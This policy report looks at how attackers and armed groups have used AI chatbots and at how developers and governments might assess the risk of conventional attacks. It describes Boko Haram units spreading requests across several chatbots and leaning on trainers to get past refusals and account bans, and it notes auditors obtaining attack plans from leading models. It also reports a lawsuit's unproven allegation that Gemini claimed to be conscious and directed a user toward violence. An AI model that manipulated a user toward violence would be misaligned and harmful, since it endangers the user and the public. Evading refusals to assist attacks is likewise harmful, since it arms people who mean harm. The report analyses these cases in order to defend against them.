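On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces master sergeant, shot himself in a rented truck outside a Las Vegas hotel as its cargo exploded. Nobody else died, and seven people had minor injuries. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that, according to police, Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, where to buy supplies and how to stay anonymous. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this a "game changer" and the first case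 he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone in the United States build a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already on the internet, along with warnings.

ChatGPT may have saved Livelsberger some time, but as a career soldier, he could probably have found the same answers elsewhere, and the explosion did little harm to others.

In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The best evidence that he used AI comes from the federal complaint against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors charged the next month with helping him. According to the complaint, records from an AI chat application show Bartkus researching how to make powerful explosions. The records don't establish that the answers improved the bomb.

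Prosecutors also alleged that Park had shipped Bartkus large amounts of explosive material and that the two had experimented together at Bartkus's home. If so, Bartkus had a supplier, a partner and some practice in addition to using a chatbot. Park died in custody weeks after being arrested, so no court tested the allegations.

The deadliest of the three explosions came in November 2025, when a car blew up near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than a dozen people. Indian authorities treated it as terrorism and identified the driver as a doctor, one of several doctors in a suspected cell. Hours earlier, police had announced the seizure of about 2,900 kilograms of explosives and bomb-making material, which they connected to the same group. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the cell was aligned with al-Qaeda and used ChatGPT to research bomb-making.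 McElroy attributes this finding to Tech Against Terrorism, the group behind the counter-terrorism benchmark, and not to Indian investigators. The claim that the cell used AI therefore has weaker official support than the claims about Las Vegas and Palm Springs.

None of these attackers was the isolated novice that AI developers usually have in mind. Livelsberger had military training, Bartkus allegedly had an accomplice, and the Delhi bomber belonged to a cell with a large stock of explosives.

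### Other cases, and what "linked to" means

Two collections give a rough idea of how often such cases come to light. Since the start of 2025, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped the plotters. It excludes people who used AI only for propaganda.

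Europol counted 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 (Cook, 2026, *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*). About half of them failed or were foiled, and the rest killed six people in total. If all eleven AI plots in ICCT's count had taken place in the EU in 2025, they would equal about a quarter of Europol's count. The actual proportion of known cases must be lower, because ICCT's count covers nearly two years and a second continent.

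By late July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's broader tracker listed more than 30 public cases of terrorism or mass violence in which AI had served as an "operational assistant", according to *the handler was the app* by Ingram, a former US counter-terrorism official. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were "linked to" more than 70 deaths.

An attack counts as linked to AI if the attacker used AI for some operational purpose, even if the AI did not make the attack possible or deadlier. A single large attack can also account for much of the total. For example, the Delhi bombing would make up roughly a fifth of 70 deaths, and its victims might well have died even if the cell had not used ChatGPT.

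Neither headline figure separates bombings from other violence. The table sorts some of the better-known cases by method.

| Case | Method | Outcome | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosives | Attacker died, seven people injured | Questions about explosives, supplies and anonymity |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Explosives | Attacker died, four people injured | Research on explosives |
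| Delhi, November 2025 | Explosives | More than a dozen people killed | Research on bomb-making |
| Pacific Palisades fire, California, January 2025 | Suspected arson | 12 people killed | Images of burning cities, and a question about legal responsibility for a fire |
| School in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Knife, outside the four methods | Three pupils injured | Help with writing a manifesto |
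| Montreal, August 2026 | Planned school attack, method not announced | Teenager arrested | Alleged help with planning |

DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes both the Palisades and Pirkkala cases. They show that an attack can be linked to AI even if AI did not help carry it out. The image of a burning city did not help start the Palisades fire, and the manifesto did not make the Pirkkala knife attack more dangerous. A tally of AI-linked attacks that included the Palisades fire would still count its 12 deaths.

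The table includes no vehicle rammings. The nearest case is the New Orleans attack of January 2025. The terrorism researchers Broekaert and Clarke note that the driver scouted the area with smart glasses. Glasses that record video may make reconnaissance less conspicuous, but that is different from a model improving the attack. The absence of clear cases fits the argument that AI adds little to vehicle attacks.

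A chatbot might also affect whether someone attempts an attack at all. In September 2025 Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, went armed to meet a truck that never came. He killed himself three days later. His father alleges in a lawsuit that Google's Gemini chatbot had convinced Gavalas that it was conscious and in love with him, and had sent him to destroy the truck and kill any witnesses. Google says Gemini identified itself as an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. The allegations are unproven. If they are true, Gemini gave Gavalas his reason to attempt an attack, and a test of its knowledge about weapons would not detect that risk.

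### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

The most detailed evidence about an armed group comes from *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published on July 10, 2026. It draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-eastern Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both of the movement's rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

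In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich describes working on the case for almost a decade and says that getting people to open up took a great deal of trust-building. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, a US military publication about African security. Interviewing them made sense because ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots. But they were not a random sample, so their accounts cannot show what share of Boko Haram's attacks involved AI.

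Juelich's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that the interviewees' accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and that only one interviewee could speak about 2025. Some summaries, including Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), give 2023 and 2024 as the dates of most of the interviews themselves.

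#### Training and AI units

Former ISWAP members said foreign Islamic State operatives came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected leaders to use chatbots. One session was attended by 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers supplied laptops, helped set up accounts, and remained available afterwards when a chatbot refused to answer. JAS members said they had learned from other jihadist contacts.

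Each faction then set up specialist units. Most had five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, though one former JAS commander described a unit of 23 working in a solar-powered room. The units consisted of engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers, according to *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), Dominican Republic Post's reprint of an Al Jazeera report. Fighters sent their questions to a commander or to the unit, whose members consulted the chatbots and sent back advice. The units used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and paid for subscriptions to several.

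This arrangement weakens two of the protections that companies rely on. Closing an account does little to stop a unit that has others, and a refusal from one company's model matters less when staff can ask five others. The group can also keep using AI if one skilled member leaves or dies.

#### Explosives, drones and planning

Interviewees said chatbots had helped them make more powerful bombs and introduced them to new types. Bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them and consulted the chatbot whenever they ran into a problem. One former fighter told Juelich in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026): "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." If that is right, one benefit was that fewer bomb-makers died while learning, which could not be seen from the size of any single attack.

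The evidence on drones is weaker. Fighters asked for advice about explosives delivered by drone, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, and some said they had used AI to improve their armed drones. But ISWAP has rarely used attack drones, so any improvement affected few attacks. DW reports that researchers believe the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM has also used AI to help modify its drones in Mali. JNIM has used drones much more often than ISWAP, but its members have not described the role of AI in as much detail.

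Much of what interviewees described was ordinary military planning. One former fighter recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 men died, and said the group had since learned from AI that sending 20 men could make more sense. The chatbot's influence is hard to judge, because commanders might have reached the same conclusion from the losses alone.

ISWAP asked a chatbot how motorcycles could jump the defensive trenches around military bases, an idea that came from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. The group later used the technique in an attack. The case illustrates Michael Kenney's distinction between technical knowledge and practical know-how. The chatbot could provide steps, but the riders still had to practise. The group could also absorb losses that would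 have ended a smaller plot.

Neither faction has acquired a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, although some interviewees said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Juelich takes that as a warning, but also argues that the focus on catastrophic weapons has drawn attention away from how armed groups use AI now. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, reached a similar view in separate research. She described the typical use as "operational assistance", including surveillance, choosing targets and basic guidance on bombs.

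### How far to trust the accounts

There are several reasons to believe the main story. Members of two rival factions described similar training and similar units, and some details, such as the 18 deaths in training, reflect poorly on the group and the technology. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported early findings from Klein's research. There are also signs of interest in AI beyond Nigeria. Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated a pro-Islamic State forum where supporters taught one another to use AI, and an Islamic State media outlet published guidance on it in 2025.

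It is less clear that AI made Boko Haram more dangerous. Ingram points out that Juelich's evidence is testimony, not chat logs or forensic analysis. Former fighters may exaggerate, misremember, or credit the chatbot with improvements that came from the foreign trainers who brought it. HSToday reports that the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that AI enabled otherwise impossible attacks.

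A widely available passage of the report, quoted by ASIS International, describes several AI-assisted improvements that together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites. A cautious reading of this passage is safer. Read alone, it sounds like a finding that AI was essential, which is hard to reconcile with the study's stated limits.

Boko Haram was extremely violent long before it used chatbots. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s. A researcher could compare the damage from ISWAP's bombs before and after the training began in 2023, but would have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of new recruits, captured weapons and changes in the army's defences.

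### Why cases cannot measure uplift

Police files record what happened when attackers used a chatbot, but measuring uplift also requires knowing what would have happened without it. Suppose investigators find 40 plots in which someone consulted a chatbot, and eight succeeded. If four would have succeeded without it, AI added four successful attacks. If eight would have, it added none. If ten would have, AI prevented two, perhaps because chat records led police to some of the plotters. A tracker would contain the same 40 entries in all three cases.

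The number of cases can also grow without any uplift. Small Wars Journal reports that Broekaert and Webber found a large increase in 2025 in plots involving commercial AI tools. Plotters used the tools to speed up research, visualize scenarios and get step-by-step guidance. But chatbots were also becoming a normal way to look things up, so investigators would see more chatbot use in plotters' search histories even if chatbots were no more useful to a bomber than a search engine.

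Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that there will probably be many more attacks involving AI, but that this does not mean there will be many more attacks overall or that more will succeed. Yuri Neves of Moonshot, an organization that works against online threats, asks whether AI gives people information they could not otherwise get. Emily Klein, also of Moonshot, sees no clear evidence that AI is creating more terrorists, but thinks it can speed someone towards violence by validating their grievances. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to lower some barriers to terrorism without suddenly transforming it.

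Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts that a determined person will eventually find most information. Hadley replies to the sceptics that models change how quickly and easily a person can use it, and that having a "bomb-making coach" is very different from finding a manual. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as uplift. The public cases contain almost none if only new information counts. Most developers' definitions also count speed, which makes Boko Haram's accounts relevant evidence, although nobody has quantified the time saved.

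Known cases are also incomplete in ways that could hide a real effect:

- Security agencies often withhold what suspects asked a chatbot, and the details may emerge only in court.
- People who run a model on their own computers leave no records with its developer.
- Most of the Boko Haram evidence concerns models from 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

Other missing cases would make AI look less dangerous. Someone who gives up after a chatbot refuses to help, or who follows a wrong answer and fails, may never come to police attention. These cases are the best evidence that safeguards or poor advice prevent attacks, but they are the least likely to appear in a tracker. AI companies can see some of the refusals in their records, but they usually can't tell a would-be attacker from a novelist or a curious teenager. Hersman notes that the relevant information is split between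 companies, intelligence agencies and researchers, so nobody has all of it.

The companies also dispute how far the older cases apply to their current products, and say their safeguards have improved greatly since 2024. Juelich did not test the latest safeguards. But US auditors obtained attack plans from four leading platforms in spring 2026, which gives some reason to doubt that the problem has gone away.

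### Organized groups and lone attackers

So far, organized groups appear to have got more practical use out of AI than lone attackers have. Such groups already have much of what a chatbot can't supply. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that lack of knowledge has rarely been the only thing holding back terrorists who want to build weapons, and that material and organizational barriers may remain after AI makes knowledge easier to get. Boko Haram had largely overcome those barriers for conventional attacks. It had explosives, experienced bomb-makers who could judge a chatbot's answers, territory where it could test devices, and fighters who could practise tactics.

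A lone attacker has more to learn than an armed group but fewer ways to use a chatbot's advice. Ingram lists stress, lack of money, poor tradecraft and having nobody to trust among the reasons amateurs fail, and a chatbot solves few of these. Testing a device is also much more likely to lead to arrest in a suburb than in rebel-held territory.

Lone attackers could still gain proportionally more from AI than groups, because groups can turn to human experts and lone attackers often can't. Dass told DW that some now use chatbots for support they once sought from "virtual planners", Islamic State members in conflict zones who coached attackers over the internet. An attacker who replaces a planner with a chatbot no longer has a contact who might lead the police to the plot. But the attacker also loses the planner's judgment about whether they are ready, and the company that runs the chatbot can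 report them to the police, which a planner would never do.

The comparison could therefore change as models get better at coaching users. It also depends partly on who gets caught and who agrees to be interviewed. Failed lone plotters rarely explain to researchers what a chatbot got wrong, while Boko Haram's former commanders had years of operations to describe. But the commanders' accounts point to a gap in tests built around novices, because a model might add little to a beginner's chance of completing a bomb and still help an experienced bomb-maker build a more powerful one.

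## Proposals for who should assess these risks and at what threshold

In August 2026 Anthropic advertised for someone to "own our conventional weapons work". *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) describes a job that covers every class of weapon and includes threat models, evaluations and rules for users. This is the closest an AI company has come to putting one person in charge of the risk from conventional attacks. But the job is on the team that enforces the usage policy, and the advertisement doesn't mention any power to delay a model or show that anyone has started the job.

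Critics want companies and governments to do more to assess these risks. They disagree about whether to organize assessments by weapon, attacker or size of harm, partly because they explain the current gap in assessment differently.

### Why the gap exists

Companies recruit by type of harm. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, including analysts for chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime. A spokesperson said the job titles name the exact harm so that the company can find the right candidates. OpenAI was looking for a researcher in biological and chemical risks.

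The claim that this practice caused the gap is only an inference. The practice could help explain why vehicle attacks have no specialist, since a company looking for weapons experts would find chemists and engineers but nobody who specializes in vehicles. It explains the missing threshold for explosives less well. Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) covered Anthropic's post for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives in March 2026, well over a year after the company had set its CBRN thresholds. Companies may instead hire for the risks already on their lists.

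Some large funders of AI safety work concentrate on catastrophes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's future, allocated $34.33 million in 2025, including about $29 million for AI and $2.5 million for biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient Giving seeks AI governance projects that reduce catastrophic risks and typically offers $200,000 to $2 million a year, according to its *Request for Proposals*. Tech Against Terrorism, by contrast, paid for its own benchmark.

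None of this shows that philanthropic funders shaped the companies' frameworks, which the companies pay for themselves. Funders more plausibly affect which outside researchers produce threat models and tests that a company could adopt.

AI safety researchers and counter-terrorism specialists have more contact than is sometimes claimed. Anthropic joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, in 2025 (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). That year GIFCT also ran a working group on how terrorists exploit AI (GIFCT, 2025). Its themes for 2026 were shared signals, gaming and young people, and terrorist financing, with no separate group for AI.

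A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. Companies deal with counter-terrorism specialists mostly through the teams that remove content and enforce rules, and those specialists may have little influence over the people who choose their frameworks' risk categories. That would fit the published documents, but nobody has traced how companies chose the categories.

### Heath's comparison

Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, compared how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat terrorism and violent extremism in their frameworks and in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. None of the frameworks has terrorism as a separate risk area. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as people who might use the weapons it already tracks.

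The system cards differ more. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 for forbidden content covered extremism, and Anthropic used it as a scenario for testers of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar language. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards, so a reader can't tell whether the tests included bombings or only propaganda.

Heath attributes the gap partly to an unresolved debate about how much terrorists use AI and how much harm this causes. If that is right, companies may have left terrorism out because they doubted the danger, and better organization would not change that doubt.

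Heath's comparison shows which documents explicitly mention terrorism, but it doesn't measure how well the companies guard against it. A developer that tests a model thoroughly on bombs but classes this as weapons testing could still get a "no" from Heath. Heath also has a stake in the subject, as a consultant who tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic and as the founder of a company that bases governance advice on such tests.

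Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) similarly criticizes governments for treating terrorism as a secondary concern in pre-release reviews. It calls on developers to make terrorist misuse a distinct category, and the organization offers to help them add its list of misuses to their tests.

One of its results complicates the case for new categories. The models in its benchmark refused most requests about explosives but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons, even though nearly every framework includes chemical weapons and almost none includes explosives. Many of the models came from developers with weaker safeguards, so this is not a fair test of the leading companies' frameworks, but it shows that a topic's inclusion in frameworks is a poor guide to how models respond to it.

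### Five options and two test cases

| Option | Owner | What would trigger action | Methods covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add explosives to the CBRN threshold | The developer's chemical weapons specialists | A test in which the model gives novices expert-level help with large bombs | Large bombs only |
| Make terrorism a category | A counter-terrorism team at the developer, with matching units in government | Undecided | All four, if the motive is political |
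| Set one severity bar for any method | The executives who run the framework | A credible scenario in which the model contributes to harm above the bar | Any method that can reach the bar |
| Keep usage policies and improve monitoring | Policy and enforcement staff | A suspicious conversation or account | All four, but only where the developer can see the model's use |
| Rely on controls over materials, drones and sites | Regulators, police and site operators | A suspicious purchase, flight or intrusion | All four, whether or not the attacker used AI |

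A bombing and a ramming show how these options differ. For the bombing, suppose a novice could already build a bomb like those used in Boston, which killed three people, and a new model would let them build one as deadly as the Oklahoma City bomb, which killed 168. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, compares the two bombings in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. The Oklahoma City bombers also had military training, so a model that supplied only information might not be enough for a novice to match them.

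For the ramming, suppose a driver asks a chatbot for help before an attack like the one in Nice, which killed 86 people.

### Adding explosives to the CBRN threshold

This is the smallest change, because companies already have the structure for it. Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* describes a specialist who would design tests for both. The company would still have to decide which test result requires stronger safeguards.

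Adding the "E" for explosives would also require new tests. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, point out that making a bomb involves different technical steps from making a virus, so a developer learns little about one by testing for the other. If a company added the "E" but kept testing mainly for biology, its tests could not show that a model had crossed the explosives threshold.

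With proper tests, this option would catch the bombing before release. It would miss the ramming completely, and also small bombs, arson and gunfire.

Salaries would be a minor cost. Anthropic's conventional weapons position pays $245,000 to $285,000, so five people at the midpoint would cost about $1.3 million a year, within the range of Coefficient Giving's grants. The larger burden falls on other work and on users. Someone who covers both chemical weapons and explosives has less time for each, and building explosives tests takes computing resources and managers' attention that might otherwise go to biology.

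Stronger safeguards would also block some requests from miners, demolition engineers and chemists, who presumably ask about explosives far more often than bombers do. A developer could block fewer of these requests by giving vetted organizations freer access. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, describes how Anthropic did something similar with its Mythos 5 model, which it first released only to selected cyber defenders. But a large mining company could pass such checks more easily than a chemistry student.

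### Making terrorism a category

Heath proposes organizing risk assessment around the attacker. Developers would regularly test their models with terrorism specialists, and companies and governments would share intelligence on how terrorists misuse models, perhaps through GIFCT. Heath also wants permanently funded terrorism units at CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and similar bodies elsewhere.

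Specialists would have the advantage of looking at a whole plot. A group might use a model for surveillance, travel and avoiding the police without asking for anything that a weapons test would measure. The Washington Examiner reports that Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, urges companies and governments to concentrate on this "operational middle ground".

The weakness of Heath's proposal is that it includes tests, intelligence and staff, but no level of capability at which a developer must hold a model back. Such a threshold would be hard to set, because tests before release measure what a model can do, and the same answer is equally useful to a terrorist and to someone with a personal grudge. Developers can only see signs of motive once people use the model, and users can lie about it.

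A terrorism team would probably test a scenario like the Oklahoma City bombing, but without a threshold it could only advise. It might also study vehicle rammings, but someone else would have to assess attacks with no political motive, such as when two men cut power in Washington State to cover a burglary.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that the risks in current frameworks suit common rules partly because most jurisdictions recognize them, but governments disagree more about who is a terrorist. Heath notes that Russia and Sri Lanka have restricted technology platforms over alleged support for extremism or misinformation about attacks. A broad terrorism category could therefore lead models to refuse journalists, historians and political dissidents. It would also cover propaganda and recruitment, which might take up most of the team's time because they are more common than bombings.

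### Setting one severity bar for any method

A developer could drop the list of weapons and ask whether its model would contribute materially to any attack that kills more than a fixed number of people. Both test cases would pass a threshold of 50 deaths, only the bombing would pass one of 100, and neither would pass the 1,000 deaths in Britain's National Risk Register. The Frontier Model Forum also cites the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which defines a catastrophe by "extraordinary levels" of casualties or disruption but gives no number, so a developer using that definition would have to argue about each case.

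The ramming would probably not trigger the rules even with a threshold of 50 deaths. Enough people would have died, but the model would have contributed too little, because the driver already knew how to drive. Applying the same rules to every method would therefore still lead to different results in practice, which seems right.

This option is the most logically consistent but also the most open-ended. Evaluators would have to consider guns, arson and anything else that might kill 50 people, and in 2025 armed assaults reached that number much more often than bombs did. Testing for all of these would require many more staff or shallower tests. Brobst proposes a less rigid review that weighs each threat's probability as well as its size. That would help with frequent attacks that each kill fewer than 50 people, but it would replace a fixed threshold with judgements that a company could change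 when a release was close.

### Keeping usage policies and improving monitoring

Two of Brobst's three main proposals need no threshold. One is for companies to work with police and intelligence agencies to find accounts used for illegal activity, even if no single conversation breaks the rules. The other, which Brobst considers the most important, is to strengthen safeguards on conventional weapons, especially against translating military manuals and designing replacement parts.

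Anthropic's conventional weapons specialist would do much of this work. The company acknowledges that the line between civilian engineering and weapons development is hard to draw, because the same capabilities serve both. A question about keeping a drone stable in wind could come from a farmer, a hobbyist or an attacker. If the developer is too restrictive, the hobbyist loses a useful tool, and the attacker may ask another model.

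Monitoring also has a problem of scale. The advertisement asks for experience with *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real, and *recall*, the share of real cases that a system flags. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning attacks, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the other users. Its recall is 90 percent, but it also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so its precision is about 0.9 percent. Sending every flagged case to the police would be indefensible, so people would have to review the cases first, which would mean reading many private conversations.

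This is the best of the four options that involve developers for preventing the ramming, because a driver's apparent intention is about the only thing a developer could detect. It could also stop the bombing if the bomber used a monitored service and revealed enough. It would fail if the bomber ran a model with published weights on a private computer.

### Controlling materials, drones and sites

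Governments could make attacks harder to carry out instead of placing requirements on AI companies. Regulators, police and site operators already do this work, and their controls apply whichever AI model an attacker used, or if the attacker used none.

A street barrier is the only measure here that could have physically stopped the vehicle in Nice. Controls on materials could also have stopped the Oklahoma City bomb, because anyone making a bomb that large has to obtain a great deal of material. Such controls would be less effective against a small bomb.

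Suppliers, cities and utilities would bear most of the burden, along with hobbyists subject to stricter drone rules. Nobody can put barriers on every street or guards at every substation. Hersman and Nelson warn that models can help people get around export controls and hide their activity, so the agencies responsible would still need to know what models can do.

### Which public body could take charge

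Heath considers the EU AI Office the only body in the comparison with real enforcement power, because it can demand access to models and impose large fines. It would therefore be the strongest public body to take charge of these risks if the EU added conventional attacks to those that developers must assess.

The United States has shown that it can act without a settled process. On June 12, 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5, because of their cyber capabilities. Anthropic restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went. Officials could presumably also force a model's withdrawal over explosives, but they have no agreed test for when they should.

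Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where cleared staff from companies and government would test models and share classified intelligence. It would prioritize CBRN risks, starting with biology. Explosives would come later, although Hersman and Nelson had argued five months earlier that companies neglect them. They also suggested that someone who uses AI to explore a bombing today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow". They give no example, but if they are right, an agency concerned only with pandemics would still have reason to look for people planning bombings.

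The center would also be poorly suited to handling reports about a suspected bomber, because Hersman would keep it separate from domestic law enforcement and have companies share patterns of suspicious behaviour, not identifiable user logs. Those limits protect privacy and make companies more willing to take part, but they conflict with Brobst's plan to find individual accounts. A government that wanted both the center and Brobst's plan would probably need two separate channels.

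Congress could also assign the job to an existing body. Senator Hassan requested the Government Accountability Office's covert tests and responded to them by calling for Congress to act. FedScoop expects her to lead the Senate's homeland security committee in the next Congress.

### The case for leaving the frameworks alone

Frameworks are meant to single out a few dangers for precautions that would be excessive for other risks. The Frontier Model Forum compares this approach with practice in nuclear energy and finance, where companies separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions. A company can enforce its rules on bombs every day without being ready to cancel a model because of bomb risks. If a dozen different risks could each require cancelling a model, managers would come under pressure to soften the response to all of them.

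Companies also do their existing safety work badly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the median company 18 percent against its criteria for good practice, and a company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach only 54 percent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority. On this view, companies that haven't settled who would stop a model with dangerous biological capabilities should do so before they write a policy on truck bombs.

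A threshold for explosives might also fail to distinguish between models. GAO obtained workable plans from all four platforms it tested. If a developer set the threshold low enough to cover such help, every leading model might already exceed it, and the developer would have to restrict them all or ignore its own rule. If it set the threshold higher, it would need an uplift trial, which is hard to run safely with explosives.

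The strongest argument is about priorities. In the illustrative figures used earlier, AI added 100 deaths a year through conventional attacks and 10,000 through a possible pandemic. If moving evaluators to explosives raised the pandemic figure by even 1 percent, that would add 100 expected deaths a year, as many as the company would prevent by eliminating AI's contribution to conventional attacks.

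That calculation depends on a pandemic estimate that nobody can check. If the catastrophic risk is also 100 deaths a year, as in the less extreme scenario, the same 1 percent is one life a year. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of work compete for the same people. Bomb technicians can't do virologists' jobs and are inexpensive for a frontier developer to hire, so the two kinds of work compete instead for computing resources and senior managers' attention. The evidence that companies manage existing categories poorly is a better reason to add new ones slowly than to skip an inexpensive first step, such as having bomb specialists question each new model and report to the people who approve its release.
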